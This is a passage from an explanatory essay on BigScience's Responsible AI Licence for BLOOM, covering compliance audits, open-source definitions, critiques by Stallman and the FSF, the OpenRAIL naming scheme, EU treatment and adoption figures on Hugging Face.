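Two large audits from Queen's University in Canada suggest that licence terms are often dropped when developers reuse a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched GitHub, a site where developers publish code, for projects that used any of 9,112 popular models, and analysed each project's code to confirm that it loaded the model rather than just mentioning it. The study then compared the licences on about 362,000 links between a model and a project, and counted 35.5% as violations of the model's terms. In 84.9% of the violations, the model had a special machine-learning licence but the project using it had a permissive one. Only 0.4% of projects using such models kept a licence of that type.

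These figures do not measure how often people break the BigScience licence. The category covers machine-learning licences in general, and the audit looked at projects' licences, not at anybody's conduct. A project can lawfully publish its own code under a permissive licence and pass on the model's bans in a separate notice. Many projects may also contain only a line of code that fetches the model from Hugging Face. Such projects might not be distributing the model, though paragraph 5 could still oblige their developers to bind users to the restrictions. The violation rate also depends heavily on the rules applied. The same researchers got 3.2% using the European Commission's compatibility rules, which were not designed for machine-learning licences.

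The second audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), examined files instead of labels. It covered models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD, permissive licences that require little more than keeping the licence text and the copyright notice. Of 4,077 such models, 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Where a model had complete paperwork, only 5.75% of the links to applications preserved its copyright notice. Large organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice.

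None of those models was under a RAIL, so the comparison is indirect, but it is still discouraging because developers were failing at a much easier task than writing thirteen bans into a contract. The researchers suspect that website design is part of the cause. Hugging Face shows the licence as a label on the model's page, while GitHub projects customarily include a licence file, and 74.2% of the GitHub applications had both the licence text and a notice. A label helps somewhat with a permissive licence, since most developers know roughly what "MIT" allows, but the word "RAIL" doesn't tell them about specific bans, such as the one on using the model to interpret a blood test. If a later user receives only the label, it is also poor evidence that they agreed to the bans.

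### Deterrence without lawsuits

The RAIL Initiative argues that the licences' use restrictions deter misuse even if nobody is actively enforcing them, because "there is always an enforcement potential". It leaves the decision to enforce to each licensor and admits that the restrictions' presence alone may not be enough. Despite his criticism, Mitchell agrees that a credible legal threat can work surprisingly well, but only against people who read the terms, can be found, and have something to lose.

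Unlike an anonymous harasser, a hospital group or a bank fits that description, and its lawyers are unlikely to approve a breach on the theory that copyright doesn't cover weights. The licence therefore probably has most influence on organisations that were already fairly cautious. It may prevent some careless uses but do little about malicious ones.

The other defence is that licences spread norms. Muñoz Ferrandis, the Hugging Face lawyer, called such licences "social vehicles" in the subtitle of *Responsible AI Licenses* (2023). The *BigScience RAIL Guide*, published by the South Korean telecommunications company SK Telecom, is a small sign of this. It tells developers who fine-tune BLOOM to apply the same or equivalent restrictions to their own models. It also tells service providers to take measures against misuse by their users, which the licence does not expressly require. The guide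 is only advice, and it doesn't show that developers followed it. But it does show that a company with no part in drafting the restrictions taught them to others without needing a court ruling on copyright.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are unacceptable, because private terms can also suppress research and competition. But they see one advantage in enforcing some narrow responsible-use terms. A developer can forbid hateful or false speech by contract, if the contract is enforceable, while the First Amendment limits what US lawmakers can do about such speech.

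## Is it open source, and how widely have such licences been adopted?

The BigScience licence is not open source by the standard definitions. Those definitions depend on a licence's terms, so the thirteen bans disqualify it even if no court ever enforces them.

### Three definitions

The best-known definition of open source comes from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that approves open-source licences. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten criteria, and the sixth rules out any restriction on using a program "in a specific field of endeavor". According to the annotation, the main aim was to stop licences from excluding commercial users, which the BigScience licence doesn't do. But the criterion also covers other fields, such as genetic research. Medicine and law enforcement are fields of endeavour too, so clauses (l) and (m) of Attachment A, which restrict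 uses in those fields, clearly fail the criterion.

The fifth criterion forbids discrimination against persons or groups. Attachment A probably passes on its face, because it restricts activities and doesn't name any person or group. For example, an immigration authority may use BLOOM to translate staff menus, but not to process an asylum claim. Clause (a), which bans breaking the law, is a problem under the annotation to this criterion. The annotation allows a licence to remind users of export controls, but not to incorporate those restrictions. By the same reasoning, clause (a) goes too far because it makes every offence committed with BLOOM a breach of the licence.

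The tenth criterion is aimed at licences that require an explicit gesture of assent, such as clicking a button, because some ways of distributing software can't support one. If BigScience required a click with every copy to make its contract easier to enforce, the licence would fail this criterion too.

The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for users' control over their software, has a simpler test. Free software must give its users four freedoms, including "freedom 0", the freedom to run the program as they wish, for any purpose. All thirteen restrictions fail this test, including clause (e), which requires users to disclose that a machine wrote the text but doesn't rule out any field of use.

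Both tests were written for software. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published the Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which applies both to whole systems and to weights alone. It requires that users be free to study, modify and share the system, and to use it "for any purpose and without having to ask for permission". The RAIL Initiative advises people whose use is harmless but forbidden to ask the licensor for permission, a requirement this definition rules out.

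The AI definition also requires a developer to publish the weights, the code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) reports that volunteers tested the definition on existing models. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, and BLOOM would probably have passed with different legal terms. Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, failed even though its licence is Apache 2.0, so it must have lacked some of the required components. The OSI says that these results are not certifications, but they suggest that BigScience disclosed more about BLOOM than some developers disclose about models with unrestricted licences.

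A ruling that nobody can own copyright in weights would not by itself make BLOOM open source. The OSI takes no position on whether weights can be copyrighted, but it requires an explicit assurance that they are freely available to all.

### What later users receive

Someone who gets BLOOM from a distributor may have fewer rights than someone who downloads it from BigScience, because the distributor can set its own terms as long as it keeps the use restrictions. For example, a company could fine-tune BLOOM and offer the result for research only, or forbid further changes.

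This flexibility is compatible with the open-source definitions, since Apache 2.0 also lets people put their own terms on modified versions. But it weakens the comparison with copyleft. The programmer Drew DeVault, in *Copyleft licenses are not “restrictive”*, argues that copyleft imposes obligations to guarantee users' rights, and leaves them free to use the software for anything, even a nuclear weapons programme. BigScience borrowed copyleft's mechanism to ensure that its bans reach later users, but its licence doesn't guarantee that those users also receive the freedoms it grants.

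### The case against use restrictions

Richard Stallman, who founded the Free Software Foundation, gives the free software movement's main arguments against use restrictions in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them*. He thinks such restrictions are mostly either superfluous or useless. Fraud is already a crime, so a licence term against it adds nothing. A state that practises torture will ignore a licence, and its courts will dismiss any lawsuit.

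The first half of this argument applies well to clause (a), but the second half is less convincing for clause (m), which is partly aimed at public authorities. Few of these authorities practise torture, and many buy software through procurement departments whose lawyers read licences, so a flat ban could well deter them.

Stallman's stronger argument is that software would become impractical to use if many developers added their own bans. An operating system contains hundreds of components. If one component's licence bans its use for processing meat and another's bans processing spinach, nobody can rely on the whole system without checking every licence. He predicts that users would switch to proprietary systems. AI products already have a mild form of this problem, since anyone combining BLOOM with StarCoder has to follow two lists of restrictions. McDuff and colleagues, who favour use restrictions,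 add that a developer whose project depends on code under the GPL, the main copyleft licence, may be unable to choose an OpenRAIL for it.

He also objects to the power that such terms give developers. He compares a licence with use restrictions to a pen sold with conditions on what the buyer may write. In his view, developers should influence the use of their programs only by choosing which functions to build.

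The pen is a good analogy for a general-purpose language model, but the suggested alternative is a poor fit because it assumes developers can leave a feature out, as they can with conventional software. BigScience could not simply omit medical advice from BLOOM, because a model learns its abilities from the training text. Developers can filter that text or train a model to refuse, but someone who has the weights can retrain it.

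The FSF applied this position to RAILs in April 2026, in a post by its licensing and compliance manager. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* quotes the reasons at length:

- RAILs don't require developers to provide what users need to control their own computing, namely the complete training inputs and settings, the trained model, and the source code for training, testing and running it.
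- A developer can still use such a licence to exercise power over users, and the moral language helps to market machine learning that is itself unethical.
- Denying people a program also prevents them from using it for the common good.
- Better remedies for injustice include public support for free tools, strong copyleft licences, and giving copyrights to organisations that can afford to enforce them.

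The first reason is accurate but weaker than it seems, because Apache 2.0 and the MIT licence don't require anyone to publish training data either. BigScience also released far more than its licence required. The complaint is fairer when a company attaches a RAIL to a model and publishes little else.

The point about the common good is the most persuasive of the four, because some of BigScience's bans are broad. Clause (m) seems to stop a lawyer from using BLOOM to help an asylum seeker. Clause (a) bans any use that breaks an applicable law, including censorship law, so a dissident who uses BLOOM to translate a banned newspaper breaches the licence.

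Supporters of RAILs disagree with the FSF partly about timing. McDuff and colleagues accept that governments are best placed to deal with a new technology in the long run, but want licences to govern its use until laws do.

### What "open" means in OpenRAIL

BigScience left the word "open" out of the title of BLOOM's licence, and this soon caused confusion. According to the RAIL Initiative, people kept asking after the release whether the model was open and whether they could redistribute it or their own versions of it. The licence allowed them to redistribute both, but this wasn't clear from the name "RAIL". Meta had also released two models, OPT-175B and SEER, under licences that arguably counted as RAILs but allowed only research.

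In August 2022 the RAIL Initiative responded with a naming scheme. A licence is a RAIL if it restricts certain uses and requires at least the same restrictions downstream. The prefix "Open" means that the licensor charges nothing and lets people relicense the material and anything derived from it as they choose, as long as the restrictions stay. Letters at the end show what the restrictions apply to:

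- D for data;
- A for an application or online service;
- M for a model;
- S for source code.

Under this scheme, a licence that restricts the use of both a model and its source code is a RAIL-MS. BLOOM's licence restricts only the model and allows free sharing, so it is an OpenRAIL-M, although that name was introduced three months after the licence.

The RAIL Initiative did not claim approval from the Open Source Initiative (OSI). Its comparison table uses the OSI's definition of "open source" as the reference point and shows use restrictions as the feature that distinguishes RAILs. The Initiative defends the word "open" on the grounds that people can get the model free of charge, change it and share it.

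The prefix "Open" is a reasonable use of an ordinary word. It separates BLOOM from research-only models, but it may also lead readers to assume that BLOOM is open source. Supporters have sometimes blurred the distinction themselves. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some developers value the label because it suggests their work can be treated "much like other open source code", apart from the restrictions. The word "other" wrongly implies that the work is open source.

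For a while it seemed possible that the definition might change instead. *On the emerging landscape of open AI*, a post on the Open Source Initiative (OSI) website, asked whether to "embrace responsible licensing as a flavor of open". Its author had studied how openly licensed photographs ended up in datasets for training face recognition, and wanted the parts of AI systems to be governed as a commons. The OSI's 2024 definition still required that use be allowed for any purpose. The OSI calls responsible development a separate conversation, and says that nothing in the definition prevents developers from following ethical principles.

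### How public authorities treat such licences

In the European Union, the open-source label can affect a developer's legal duties. The AI Act exempts providers of open-source general-purpose models from some requirements, which the law firm Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* describes as certain duties to produce technical documentation and to inform companies that build on the model. Exempt providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

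The exemption requires a free and open-source licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution. The Act doesn't adopt the OSI's definition, so a licence like BigScience's may still qualify even though it fails that definition. Qualifying would make little practical difference to a project as well documented as BLOOM, but it would matter more to a company that wants to publish its weights without disclosing how it made them.

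PEReN, a French government centre of expertise that supports digital regulators, compares generative AI models by how open they are. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) quotes its preference for a high degree of openness combined with a "license which does not allow unethical usage". By that standard, BLOOM scores better with its use restrictions than it would without them, the reverse of the OSI's assessment.

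### Adoption on Hugging Face

Hugging Face has the best data on how many developers use these licences, because uploaders can label each model repository with a licence. The two studies by McDuff and colleagues give four counts.

| Date | Repositories under a RAIL | Share of licensed repositories |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 209 | 1% |
| January 2023 | 4,035 | 10% |
| January 2024 | 41,700 | 24.0% |
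| 2025 | about 79,000 | 12.1% |

In January 2024, RAILs were the second most common type of licence among 174,163 licensed repositories, behind Apache (38.1%) and ahead of MIT (17.5%) and the Creative Commons licences (7.5%). By downloads, RAILs ranked fourth, behind all three.

Much of the early growth came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022 under an adaptation of BLOOM's licence. Thousands of people fine-tuned it, for instance to draw in a particular style, and uploaded the results with the use restrictions attached, as the pass-on duty required. McDuff and colleagues found that text-to-image models were the most common type under these licences, and attributed this to Stable Diffusion. Many of the uploaders probably wanted to make pictures and kept the licence that came with the model, so the count of 41,700 repositories is better evidence that the label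 spreads with a popular model than that developers seek out use restrictions.

The 2025 figure comes from McDuff and colleagues, who examined 1,704,180 models, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. They report that 12.1% of models used RAILs and 61.5% used open-source licences, meaning the MIT, Apache, BSD and GPL families. These must be shares of the licensed models, since only about 38% of all models had any licence. Roughly 79,000 repositories therefore used RAILs, nearly twice as many as in January 2024, while the number of licensed repositories almost quadrupled.

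The two studies also define the category differently. In 2024 the researchers counted 3,566 repositories under the Llama 2 licence separately from RAILs. In 2025 they used "RAIL" for any licence with behavioural-use clauses, and named Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models as examples. Some of these are not OpenRAILs. Llama 2's licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to obtain a further licence.

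A broader category should produce a higher share, so the change in definition can't explain the fall. Including Llama 2 in the 2024 count raises the share to 26.0%, which makes the later drop to 12.1% look steeper. The size of the drop is uncertain, partly because both studies depend on labels that uploaders choose and on how the researchers sorted unusual licences. McDuff and colleagues describe the result as continued large-scale adoption. That is fair for the absolute numbers, but use restrictions were becoming less common relative to ordinary open-source licences.

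### New licences and a common standard

Mitchell saw a parallel with open-source history when BigScience turned BLOOM's licence into a general form in August 2022. The GNU General Public License was likewise a reusable version of licences written for particular programs, such as the text editor Emacs. But many projects share the same GPL text, whereas developers have kept rewriting the RAILs.

McDuff and colleagues tried to bring some order to this with their licence generator, released online in March 2024. By May 2025 its users had created 308 licences, not counting obvious tests. The projects included computer vision for monitoring salmon, models for self-driving cars and a 3D object generator from the games company Roblox. More than half of the licences covered models, and nearly half covered source code, which BigScience had deliberately left unrestricted.

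The most popular option was a research-only licence, which BigScience's approach would not count as "open". Among the generator's users, those who wanted to ban harmful uses often wanted to limit other uses too. The sample is small and self-selected, and some users may have created a licence without releasing a model under it.

The standards body IEEE has since published standard 2840 on responsible AI licensing, which the RAIL Initiative had worked on. McDuff and colleagues hope it will make the wording of these licences more consistent and easier to track. Licences still varied widely in August 2026, when Cooley described those for open-weight models as "increasingly customized" and advised companies to check them for limits on use, scale, branding and the training of competing models.

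### Developers who dropped the restrictions

Some developers have gone back to conventional licences. The Chinese company DeepSeek attached use restrictions to its V3 model but released R1, its reasoning model, under the MIT licence. The Allen Institute for AI first published Dolma, a collection of training text, under its own ImpACT licence, which restricts use. It later switched Dolma to an open data licence, which allowed it to release OLMo, a language model trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0. According to McDuff and colleagues, Stable Diffusion moved from a licence with use restrictions to an open-source one and then back.

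They suggest that developers care about how people use their models but are wary of the uncertainty of clauses no court has tested. This is plausible, though they offer no direct evidence of DeepSeek's reasons. A company that wants as many people as possible to build on its model also has a commercial reason to choose a licence that corporate lawyers know. Microsoft takes a middle course with its Phi models, using an open-source licence and putting non-binding advice on high-risk uses in the documentation.
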